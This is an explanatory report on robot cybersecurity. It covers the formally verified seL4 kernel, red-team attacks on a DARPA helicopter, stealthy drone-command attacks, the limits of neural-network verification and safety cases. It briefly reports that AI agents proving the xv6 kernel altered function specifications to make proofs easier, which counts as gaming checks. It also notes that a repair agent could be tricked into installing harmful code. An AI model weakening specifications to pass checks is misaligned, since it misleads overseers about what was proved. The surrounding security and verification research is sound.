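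If the request is a 64-bit number, it has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A proof needs only three cases, because the request must be below −1, from −1 to 1, or above 1. The output stays within the limits in all three, so the claim holds for every input. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

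The proof covers only the properties in the specification. A program that always outputs 0 would also meet this specification, but the robot would never move. Even with the proof, another program could change the limit in memory or send commands straight to the motors. To rule that out, engineers need a proof about the kernel, which controls each program's access to memory and devices.

### What seL4 isolates

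seL4, the microkernel in the earlier comparison with Linux, has about 10,000 lines of C. Researchers in Sydney finished proving its functional correctness in 2009. This means that the code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing more, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program that the processor runs. On processors with that extension, users don't have to trust the compiler either.

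Programs on seL4 need a capability for everything they do. A capability combines a reference to an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, with rights over it, such as permission to read or send. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe two properties that follow from the proofs if the designers set up the system correctly. Authority confinement means that no component gains more rights than the system's access policy allows. Integrity means that no component can modify data unless the policy allows it to.

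Suppose the policy lets a robot's camera program send messages to its navigation program and do nothing else outside its own memory. An attacker who takes over the camera program can alter that program's data. The attacker can also affect the navigation program's message buffer and whether the navigation program is waiting for a message, but can't change its map or access the motor controller. Another proof covers confidentiality: a component can't learn another's data without permission. That proof doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program could infer secrets from how long operations take.

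The seL4 Foundation reports that the verified code has had no functional correctness defects in more than 15 years of use. The foundation promotes seL4, but it also reports defects in the parts without a proof, including the boot code and the version for several processor cores. Proofs also found many mistakes that testing had missed. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, 2014) reports that early use of the C code revealed 16 defects before the main proof work on it began, and that the proof revealed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

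### Twenty person-years, or eleven

Published figures for the effort of verifying seL4 differ because they cover different work. Klein puts the correctness proof at 20.5 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and about 11 into seL4 itself. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives only the 11. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives a figure of about 25, which includes designing and writing the kernel. The security proofs took another 4.1 person-years, and the proof about the compiled program took about 2.

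Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so proving it correct took about five times as much work, even excluding the work on the tools. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grows in proportion to the code, a kernel ten times as large would take 100 times the work, or about 1,100 person-years. Linux, with 26 million lines, would take nearly seven million times the work.

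Dividing software into separate parts reduces the work of proving it secure. Because that work grows with the square of the software's size, each of ten equal parts needs a hundredth of the work, or a tenth in total. Real parts save less, because their specifications also have to describe how they interact. The functions inside seL4 depend on one another too closely to be divided this way, but the programs that run on top of it can benefit because the kernel isolates them from one another. Simplicity is therefore worth more to engineers who want a proof than to those who only test.

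### A helicopter that hackers could crash

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested these methods on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that weighs 2.1 tonnes and can fly itself. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that hackers couldn't get in.

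In 2013, DARPA hired a red team, professionals who attack a system to test it. In less than an hour, the team broke into the helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The mission computer, which communicates with the ground, ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux as one large program with no internal barriers.

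The researchers developed their remedy on a quadcopter with a similar layout. Its flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors. Its mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. Outside commands can reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

The redesigned mission computer runs seL4. A virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer, runs on top of seL4 and contains Linux with the camera and Wi-Fi software. The designers assumed that an attacker might control everything in the virtual machine. Three other components run outside Linux, one each for the radio, the cryptography and the connection to the flight computer.

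The radio component passes each command from the ground, still encrypted, to the cryptography component, which decrypts it and checks that it came from the ground station. If it did, the cryptography component sends it to the driver for the flight computer. No other component can send anything to that driver. Linux can give the cryptography component image data to send to the ground, but it can't read that component's memory, which holds the keys. An intruder with root access to Linux would therefore control the camera and Wi-Fi but couldn't steer the quadcopter. On Unitree's G1 EDU, by contrast, a flaw in the chatbot gave access to the motors.

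Klein and colleagues assume that the encryption is strong and correctly programmed. They leave out radio jamming and attacks that flood the link to the ground station. Cofer and colleagues point out that nobody can keep an attacker off the radio spectrum, so they required the aircraft to follow a preset plan if it lost contact.

### From the quadcopter to the Little Bird

Boeing's engineers, most of whom weren't verification specialists, then rebuilt the helicopter's software in stages. They first ran the existing mission software in a single virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, but it let them then divide the software among several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They rewrote the most critical parts, including communication and cryptography, as small programs that run directly on seL4. They wrote these programs in Ivory, a language that prevents many common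 memory errors. The camera software continued to run on Linux.

The red team received all the code and documentation and had six weeks to break in again. When the team failed, the researchers gave it root access to the camera's virtual machine, and it still couldn't break out of that machine.

In February 2017, the Little Bird took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with two test pilots aboard, and the red team attacked it in flight. One attack used a USB socket, normally used for recording data, to plant a virus that was supposed to spread through the mission software and disable the camera. The other used tampered camera software to try to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely without the safety pilot touching the controls.

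DARPA overstates what the team had proved when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their part of the system. Klein and colleagues had proofs about the kernel and much of the automatic set-up, but their argument for the security of the whole system was informal. A program can follow Ivory's rules and still do the wrong thing. The network component was ordinary C, and the flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like the kernel's. The team accepted VxWorks because the flight computer could communicate with the outside only through the mission computer.

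The before-and-after comparison is still good evidence, because the red team had far more access at the end and achieved much less. DARPA also invited people at the 2021 hacker conference DEF CON to steal a drone protected by seL4, and according to Heiser, nobody succeeded. But these tests can't separate the effect of the proof from the effect of the redesign. An unverified microkernel in the same layout might have stopped the same attacks. In the earlier study of Linux flaws, an unverified microkernel would have stopped most of the preventable attacks.

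### An operating system proved with AI agents

A proof that takes 11 person-years makes sense for a kernel that thousands of products can share, but hardly for one company's robot. AI is reducing the labor required. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system from MIT. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, the language closest to the processor's own instructions. It resembles Linux more than seL4 does because it includes a file system and device drivers.

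The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, a fifth of which came from automatic tools. The two researchers chose the method and helped design the main specifications, and the agents wrote the proofs. Half of the roughly 6,000 prompts the researchers typed had 13 words or fewer.

They proved that the kernel keeps its own data consistent whatever other programs do, even if the power fails at any moment. For the whole system, they proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the screen can show only those words or one of a list of permitted errors. The proof covers eight processor cores working at once, as well as the boot code and hand-written assembly, which seL4's proof assumes to be correct.

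The researchers found 11 bugs, some of them serious, in xv6, a short operating system that students have used for years. Ten were in the kernel and one was in a text-search program. One kernel bug could put a processor core to sleep just after a program became ready to run, which on a robot might delay the motor controller. Another could make the processor run old instructions left over from a previous program. Ten bugs in 6,657 lines is about 1.5 per thousand lines, within the range that Biggs and colleagues cite for ordinary software.

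| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 8,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 11 person-years, plus 9 for tools | 102 days, two researchers and AI agents |
| Reported cost | $362 per line of code, including writing the kernel | Under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
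| Leaks between programs | Proved later, except through timing | Not proved |
| Limit on response time | Separate analysis | None |

The costs aren't directly comparable. Klein counts labour, which comes to roughly $3 million for the whole kernel, while the $3,000 for xv6 leaves out the researchers' time. If both researchers had worked on xv6 on all 102 days, they would have spent a little over half a person-year, about a twentieth of the 11 person-years for seL4. They could also use a ready-made formal model of the processor and proof methods others had developed since 2009, and the two teams proved different things. Still, these differences probably don't explain a gap this large, and the agents must have saved a great deal of work.

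AI also makes it easier to keep a proof up to date, which matters for robots that receive regular updates. On seL4, a small improvement that took a day to program took two or three days to verify, and one large improvement took five months. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof to a new version of xv6 26 times. The typical move took an agent 35 minutes, and the slowest took about 12 hours. A manufacturer with similar tools could require a new proof before each update to its fallback controller, instead of putting the controller on a chip that nobody can rewrite.

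### Missed deadlines and leaked keys

The xv6 proof covers what the system must never do, but doesn't guarantee that it will do anything. A kernel that froze at start-up and stayed frozen would satisfy the theorem. The researchers point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it works, but such a test can't rule out a later freeze.

A walking robot may fall if its controller freezes, and its balancing loop may allow only a millisecond for each correction. The proof therefore has to guarantee a maximum delay, because a controller proved only to run eventually could still run too late to prevent a fall.

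Klein describes how the team calculated seL4's worst-case response time to an urgent signal. The first analysis gave about a second, long enough to miss 1,000 corrections. After the team redesigned parts of the kernel, the calculated limit fell to 481 microseconds. The longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds, but a designer has to plan for the calculated limit, which leaves just over half of each cycle for everything else at 1,000 cycles per second. The figures were for a type of processor that is now mostly obsolete, and Heiser reports that his group has recently redone the analysis for newer ones.

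The controller also needs enough processor time, which an intruder might try to use up. A newer version of seL4 lets designers set a strict limit on each program's processor time. For example, a network driver might get 2 microseconds out of every 10, so it could never use more than 20% of the processor, even if an attacker controlled it. Heiser expects the proof for this version to be finished in 2027.

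The other gap in the xv6 proof is that the theorem doesn't rule out one program obtaining another's data. On a robot, such a leak could affect movement as well as privacy. In the HACMS quadcopter, for example, the camera software can't send flight commands, but if it could obtain the ground station's keys, an attacker could use them to forge commands that the cryptography component would accept.

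### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

The xv6 project also produced a proof that was correct but useless. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so the kernel had nothing to recover. The proof checker accepted the proof because it was correct under that assumption. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it near the end, when they asked an agent whether all the parts were finished, and the team then had to produce a proper theorem.

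Early in the project, agents had also changed the specifications of individual functions to make the proofs easier, so the researchers kept specifications and proofs in separate files. They didn't have to review every specification, because a bad one would usually make the final proof fail. But people still have to check that the final theorem means what they intend. For the theorem about what appears on the screen, they have to check about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus the model of the processor. That is far less than 1.6 million lines, but still a lot to read carefully.

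For a robot, even stating the right theorem to prove may be hard. "The arm never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second" is easy to write down, but "the robot never hurts anyone" would first require mathematical definitions of a person and of harm.

### Harmful commands from authorised users

HACMS was designed to reject forged commands, but Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to. They concede that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity.

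*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studies commands of this kind for drones. A stealthy attack uses only correctly formatted and authenticated messages. In one example, the attacker opens a drone's parachute while the drone is still climbing. In another, the attacker changes several control settings, each to a value within its permitted range, but the combination makes the drone crash. In a third, the ground station sends a different number of waypoints than it announced, and the drone may later follow part of an old route. Isolation doesn't help in any of these cases, because the system is supposed to deliver commands from the ground station.

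The team added a monitor that checks each command against rules about the drone's current state and the messages it has already received. For example, the monitor blocks the parachute command if the drone is gaining height. The monitor is needed because isolation alone would let through harmful commands from a hacked ground station. It also relies on the isolation, which keeps an intruder in the network software from sending commands around it.

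The monitor recognised all three attacks, but the team had written its rules with those attacks in mind. Like a Simplex switch, it protects only against dangers that someone has thought of. The rules can also block a useful command. For example, a skilled pilot might want to open the parachute at a forbidden moment to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

In tests on simulated drones, the average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with the autopilot software ArduPilot, and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with another autopilot, PX4. Almost all of the PX4 increase came from the way the team passed data between the isolated parts. A delay of 7 milliseconds hardly matters for a pilot's commands, but it would be too long inside a fast balancing loop.

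### False readings and faulty chips

A controller proved correct can still act on false data. Given the false knee reading from the earlier example, it would calculate the correction that its specification requires, and the knee would overshoot. Similarly, an attacker who controlled the Little Bird's camera software couldn't reach the other components, but could send false data to the program that managed the mission. Klein and colleagues therefore stress that this program has to check what it receives from the camera.

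Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as its documentation describes. Heiser warns that radiation, overclocking or an attack called Rowhammer can break this assumption. Rowhammer accesses some memory cells so often that the values in neighbouring cells change. A program can use this to alter protected memory even when the kernel blocks direct access to it.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model of the hardware against three implementations. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. For instance, the disk in the model always handled requests in order, but the one they compared it with sometimes didn't. They corrected the model and adapted the proof, which would otherwise have applied to a disk that xv6 didn't use.

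A proof about a robot's own software also can't secure the manufacturer's servers. A verified kernel in every DJI vacuum would not have fixed the flaw in DJI's cloud service.

### Vehicles that run seL4

Electric cars are the largest known civilian use of seL4 in vehicles. According to Heiser, the Chinese manufacturer NIO introduced seL4 in 2024 with the ONVO L60. ChinaEVHome's *NIO's SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025) reports that by September 2025, cars from all three of NIO's brands had its operating system, SkyOS. But NIO's slides list four variants of SkyOS and describe only two as based on seL4, so knowing that a car has SkyOS isn't enough to tell which of its functions rely on the verified kernel.

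Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace ran its existing software for groups of drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included a real onboard computer. Two of its programs had to run elsewhere because they didn't fit on one processor core, and seL4's support for several cores was still in development.

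The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a version of the Throwbot 3 with seL4 added. The Throwbot 3 is a small reconnaissance robot that police and soldiers can throw into a building. Another team has run ROS 2 on seL4 as a proof of concept for US Army ground vehicles. ABB has evaluated seL4 for protection and control systems in energy and transport, but not for its robot arms. The abstracts mention no humanoid or household robots.

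seL4 has spread slowly partly because it has no file system, network software or device drivers of its own. Heiser admits that most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of his university. His group now offers LionsOS, a set of small components that supplies much of what is missing. A second-year student wrote one of its network drivers, which has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device.

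The limit of one core is harder to work around on a large robot. The main computer in Unitree's G1 has eight cores, and Unitree would have to give up most of that computing power to run the verified version of seL4. A more practical choice would be to leave Linux on the main computer and put seL4 on a separate, smaller processor that runs the fallback controller and has the only connection to the motors.

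## When is a simpler robot worth the lost capability?

With a verified fallback controller on a separate small processor, a robot could keep its Linux computer, cameras and internet connection. Some specialists would rather remove some of these, while others would keep them all and focus on fixing flaws quickly. A manufacturer can do some of each, but it has to decide where to spend most of its limited budget.

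### Remove, contain or repair

Danzig would remove functions and connections from critical systems. Analytics Drift reports that *M-Trends 2026*, from the security company Mandiant, gives similar advice for computers in general. It recommends shrinking the attack surface and eliminating whole categories of vulnerability, because defenders can't keep up with attackers everywhere. The best evidence against removal would be a rise in accidents. If a robot without its rear camera backed into people more often, and those injuries outnumbered the ones that attacks would have caused, its designers should have kept the camera.

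Sha and Heiser favour containment, which keeps the complex software but limits it with a small, well-checked part. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) applies this to robots that run on large AI models, splitting the software into a large controller and a compact safety module that engineers can verify with existing tools. To refute containment, a red team with full control of the complex software would have to injure a test dummy without breaking any limit that the small part enforces. Bao and colleagues' attacks on safety filters came close to this.

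Alias Robotics would keep robots connected and defend them with AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose software agents that learn how a robot normally behaves, detect unusual connections, and write and install repairs themselves. Robots in a fleet would also share warnings about attacks. The case for this approach would be much weaker after an attack that did its damage before any repair could arrive. A patch within two hours would be very fast, but it would be too late to prevent injuries if an intruder in control of 10,000 mowers used them to hurt people in the first ten minutes.

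An agent that can rewrite a robot's software needs something close to root access, which makes it part of the trusted computing base. An intruder who took over the agent, or tricked it into installing a harmful "repair", could control the whole fleet. So a heavy robot with such an agent would still need a limit on its motors that the agent can't change.

### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows what the choice between a capable fleet and a simpler one depends on. Suppose the capable fleet accidentally injures 20 people a year. The simpler fleet injures 30, because it perceives less of its surroundings. An attack on either whole fleet would injure 1,500 people. The yearly probability of such an attack is p for the capable fleet and p/10 for the simpler one, so the expected numbers of injuries per year are

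capable fleet: 20 + 1,500p

simpler fleet: 30 + 150p

The simpler fleet is safer when 20 + 1,500p is greater than 30 + 150p, which is true when p is above about 0.74%.

| Yearly chance of an attack on the capable fleet | Injuries, capable fleet | Injuries, simpler fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21.5 | 30.2 |
| 0.74% | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| 2% | 50 | 33 |
| 5% | 95 | 37.5 |

A probability of 0.74% a year means one attack every 135 years on average, and nobody has run a robot fleet anywhere near that long. Suppose ten similar fleets have each operated for five years without a fleet-wide attack. The chance of this record would be 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, if p were 0.1%, and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, if p were 2%. The record is therefore compatible with probabilities on both sides of the threshold, even though the best choice differs between them.

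Ruling out a p above 0.74% with 95% confidence would take about 400 fleet-years without an attack. By then, data from the early years would reveal little about current attackers or software. Experts could estimate p from the flaws they find and the number of people with a motive to exploit them, but they probably could not reliably tell 0.5% from 1%.

The other numbers matter too. In general, the threshold is

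p = A / (H × (1 − r))

where A is the number of extra accidental injuries in the simpler fleet, H the number of injuries in an attack, and r the share of the attack risk that remains after simplification. In the example, r is one tenth. If simplification removed the risk of attack completely, the threshold would be 0.67%, and if it only halved the risk, the threshold would be 1.33%. The result therefore depends fairly little on how well simplification stops attackers, as long as it stops a good share of them.

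The number of extra accidents matters much more. If it were 50 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 3.7%. If it were zero, the simpler fleet would be safer at any p above zero. Removing the G1's chatbot probably has almost no effect on how often the robot bumps into people, so an owner who doesn't use the chatbot can remove it without estimating p. Removing a camera that detects people is a much harder decision because it could cause more accidents.

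The same calculation applies to containment. Suppose a speed limit on a separate chip reduces the injuries from an attack on the capable fleet from 1,500 to 150, but causes two more accidental injuries a year because the robots sometimes stop abruptly. Expected injuries are then 22 + 150p. This is fewer than for the simpler fleet at any realistic p, and fewer than for the unprotected capable fleet when p is above about 0.15%. But the limit loses this advantage if an attacker can bypass it.

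All these calculations leave out the value of the robots' work. Suppose the capable fleet does work worth $5 million more a year than the simpler one, and a regulator would spend $500,000 to prevent one injury. The extra work is then worth as much as preventing 10 injuries a year, which doubles the threshold to 1.48%. People can reasonably disagree about both figures, especially since the company earns the $5 million while passers-by bear much of the risk. The calculations also treat all injuries equally, from a bruise to a death.

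### What driverless cars show about capability

The example assumes that a robot that perceives more has fewer accidents. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 3 crashes instead of about 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction was 82%, or about 183 instead of 1,024.

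Luck can't explain most of the difference, even though three is a small number. If the cars' true average over this distance were 9 serious crashes, which would still be 84% below the human figure, they would have had three or fewer only about 2% of the time.

The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only surface streets, because its cars have driven too little on freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where they drive most. The group includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo can't make that comparison from crash records, because nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk.

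The group of human-driven cars also includes old ones with fewer safety features. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this problem in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

Other weaknesses in the comparison are harder to correct. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo has no suitable data on when people drive. The comparison would make its cars look less safe than they are if they drive a larger share of their miles at night than people do, and safer if that share is smaller. None of Waymo's cities has much snow, and its cars haven't driven far enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

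The human drivers' figure for all injury crashes includes an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police, about 32% of the total. Without that estimate, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figure for serious crashes in this way, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo does the analysis itself but publishes the data so that others can repeat it.

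The results show that a complex, connected machine need not be dangerous in ordinary use. They are weaker evidence that better perception prevents accidents, because they compare a machine with people and not with a simpler machine. Some of the benefit may come from obeying the speed limit and eliminating drunk driving, neither of which requires much perception. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% rarer. This difference would make sense if perception helps most when the car can avoid a danger it detects, since a car has few ways to avoid being hit from behind. Researchers could test this directly by running the same car with fewer sensors, in simulation or on a closed track, and counting the crashes.

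Fully disconnecting Waymo's cars would also remove their access to remote human help. When a car encounters an unusual situation, it can request more information from a person at a remote centre, and Waymo considers this part of the reason it has been able to expand safely.

Crash rates from normal operation can't show what would happen in an attack. Over their entire history, Waymo's cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than would be expected at the rate for human drivers. One fleet-wide attack that caused 841 injury crashes would cancel that benefit.

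### Which neural networks can engineers verify?

Containment would be easier if engineers could verify the neural network that controls the robot, not just the small part that limits it. Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which tested 13 tools.

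A network's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. Researchers most often try to prove that a network has local robustness, which means that no small change to one particular input changes its answer. For example, a tool might prove that an image classifier gives a photo of a stop sign the same label as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than a set limit.

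One way to verify a neural network is to calculate the range of possible values at each step. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example in which this method produces too wide a range. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. A network calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then adds the two results. The answer is always 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a tool that keeps only the ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2 for each intermediate result, and therefore −4 to 4 for their sum.

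The calculated range is safe but twice as wide as it should be, and such errors grow from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method for parts of a network, its limits were off by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. Better methods track how the values are related, but they need far more memory. If the range is still too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases, often according to whether a particular neuron is active, and each split can double the number of cases.

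The competition's networks show how the size that researchers attempt depends on the property.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when selected pixels change slightly |
| Image classifiers for indoor robots | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
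| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel's brightness changes by at most 1/255 of the full range |
| Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft | 13,000 | The turning advice follows set rules over whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | From every state the certificate counts as safe, the machine stays safe |

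The last two properties are closest to what a robot needs, because they concern the machine's behaviour over a whole range of situations. They also involve the smallest networks. The safety certificates cover machines whose state consists of only two to six numbers, while a humanoid's state includes dozens of joint angles and speeds, plus camera images.

The winning tool settled 3,164 cases in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. But eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. A separate checker confirmed every step of the xv6 proof, but neural network tools don't yet have to produce proofs that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

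A neural network that is easier to verify may also be less capable. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained so that tools can prove their robustness. The best classifier that had to tolerate brightness changes of 2/255 labelled 85% of normal images correctly, but the best one that had to tolerate changes of 8/255 labelled only 58% correctly. A robot with that second error rate would be unreliable at detecting a person in its way.

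The models that control the most advanced robots are far larger than any of these networks. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared robot controllers built on AI models with between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters. Even the smallest is about 14 times the size of the competition's largest image classifier and 500,000 times the size of its largest safety certificate. The largest model learned from far fewer examples, scoring 87.8% after 10 demonstrations, compared with 85.6% for the smallest after 50. This gives robot makers a good reason to use larger models, which are even further beyond what engineers can verify.

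*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that many tools handle only fairly shallow networks of a simple type. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports partial guarantees for a larger model, GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. These guarantees cover individual layers, for small changes around a handful of sample inputs, and don't limit what the whole model will do.

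For now, engineers who want a proof of safety need a separate safety module that they can verify, as *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* proposes. Yu and colleagues' largest model takes about 216 milliseconds to produce each batch of movements, so a walking robot would need a faster controller underneath it anyway. A small module could check commands there, but it can enforce only rules about things it can measure. It could limit an arm's speed using the joint sensors alone. To keep the arm away from people, it would have to locate them, which again requires a camera and probably a large network that nobody can verify.

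AI may help improve the tools. The runner-up in the competition was Vibecheck, a verifier made by "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and AI writes the code. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Both manufacturers and intruders can use AI agents to find flaws in robots. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Whether that makes robots safer depends largely on how fast repairs arrive, and the 2026 evidence on this is mixed.

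The Verizon *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing a patch, up from 32, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that flaws attackers were known to have exploited took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). But the security company Synack reported that the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Synack's figures come from its own customers, who pay to have their systems tested and probably repair them faster than most organisations do.

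These figures mostly describe office computers and websites. Robots may well do worse, since SharkNinja took 20 weeks to fix its vacuums' cloud service.

Attackers are getting faster too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports on a study by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Among flaws that attackers are known to have used, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. About 23% had already been exploited by the day of publication, down from 29%, so even an instant repair after publication would have come too late for some victims.

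Garrity also counted 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. He concludes that the most advanced AI is more likely to help defenders. The count supports this only in part, because it leaves out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

Finding more flaws also doesn't help until someone repairs them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its AI models to look for flaws in other organisations' software. VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,096 had reached the software's maintainers and 202 were marked as fixed (Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI Metric*). Some of the rest may be duplicates or false alarms, but people have to check each one, and VulnCheck identifies this checking as a bottleneck.

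Faster discovery of software flaws strengthens the argument for removing functions, because removing a function's code also removes any flaws in it. But faster discovery also makes slow updates to offline robots more dangerous.

Containment benefits most clearly, because defenders can use AI to search a 10,000-line component repeatedly until it finds no more flaws. They can also use it to prove the component correct, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did with xv6. Even an attacker with a better AI model can't find a flaw that the proof rules out, but can still use AI to look for false assumptions in the proof or for harmful movements that the limits allow.

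Rapid repair depends on speeding up every step, including installation. Suppose a manufacturer releases a patch on the day a flaw is published, owners take 43 days to install it, and attackers take 30 days to turn the flaw into a working attack. The robots are then exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days and owners are no faster, the exposure grows to 40 days. Automatic updates that reach every robot within two days would prevent this exposure, but they would not help if the manufacturer, like Hypershell, declined to receive vulnerability reports.

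Automatic updates also carry a risk, because a faulty patch that makes robots fall would reach the whole fleet as quickly as a good one. A manufacturer with 10,000 robots could update 100 first and wait a day before updating the rest. A bad patch would then affect only those 100 robots, but the other 9,900 would remain open to attack for one more day.

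## How would a maker show that a robot stays safe when hacked?

A manufacturer that claims a separate chip limits its robot's speed, whatever the main computer does, can support the claim with a safety case. This is a document that links claims to evidence, such as test results, through arguments that a buyer, insurer or regulator can check. A large claim usually depends on several smaller ones, so the document branches like a tree, with the evidence at the ends of the branches.

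A good case also lists the doubts that could defeat it. For example, 50 successful braking tests support a claim that a robot can stop in time, but if all 50 took place on a dry floor, the manufacturer has to test on a wet floor too or limit the claim to dry floors.

A safety case is worth little if the people writing it look only for evidence that the machine is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

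### A cart with a hostile computer

Take a warehouse cart that weighs 200 kg with its load and travels at up to 2 metres per second. Its main computer runs Linux, plans routes and connects to the warehouse's network. A separate chip, the limiter, can cut the motors' power and apply the brakes. The manufacturer makes this claim:

The cart never strikes a person while travelling faster than 0.3 metres per second, even if an attacker has root access to its main computer.

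The cart has 9 joules of kinetic energy at 0.3 metres per second, compared with 400 joules at full speed. The claim depends on four other claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter brakes the cart whenever it is going too fast | A proof or full review of the limiter's code, and tests in which the main computer demands full speed | The limiter's hardware could fail |
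| The main computer can't alter the limiter | A diagram of every connection between the two, and an attack by a red team that starts with root access | An update service or a technician's laptop might be able to rewrite the limiter |
| The limiter receives true readings of the cart's speed and of people nearby | Sensors that connect only to the limiter, and tests with dark clothing, dust and slipping wheels | Someone could dazzle the scanner with a laser |
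| The cart can always stop safely | Brakes that springs close when the power fails, and measured stopping distances with the heaviest load on the steepest ramp | The load could slide off and hit someone |

The doubt about the technician's laptop is realistic, since the attackers who used the Triton malware reached a refinery's safety controllers through an engineering workstation. If the limiter and the main software shared a processor, a wiring diagram would no longer be enough, and the manufacturer would need a proof of isolation like seL4's.

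The third claim is the hardest to support. Suppose the limiter and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the cart then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 0.4 metres before it starts to brake and another

(2² − 0.3²) / (2 × 1) ≈ 1.96 metres

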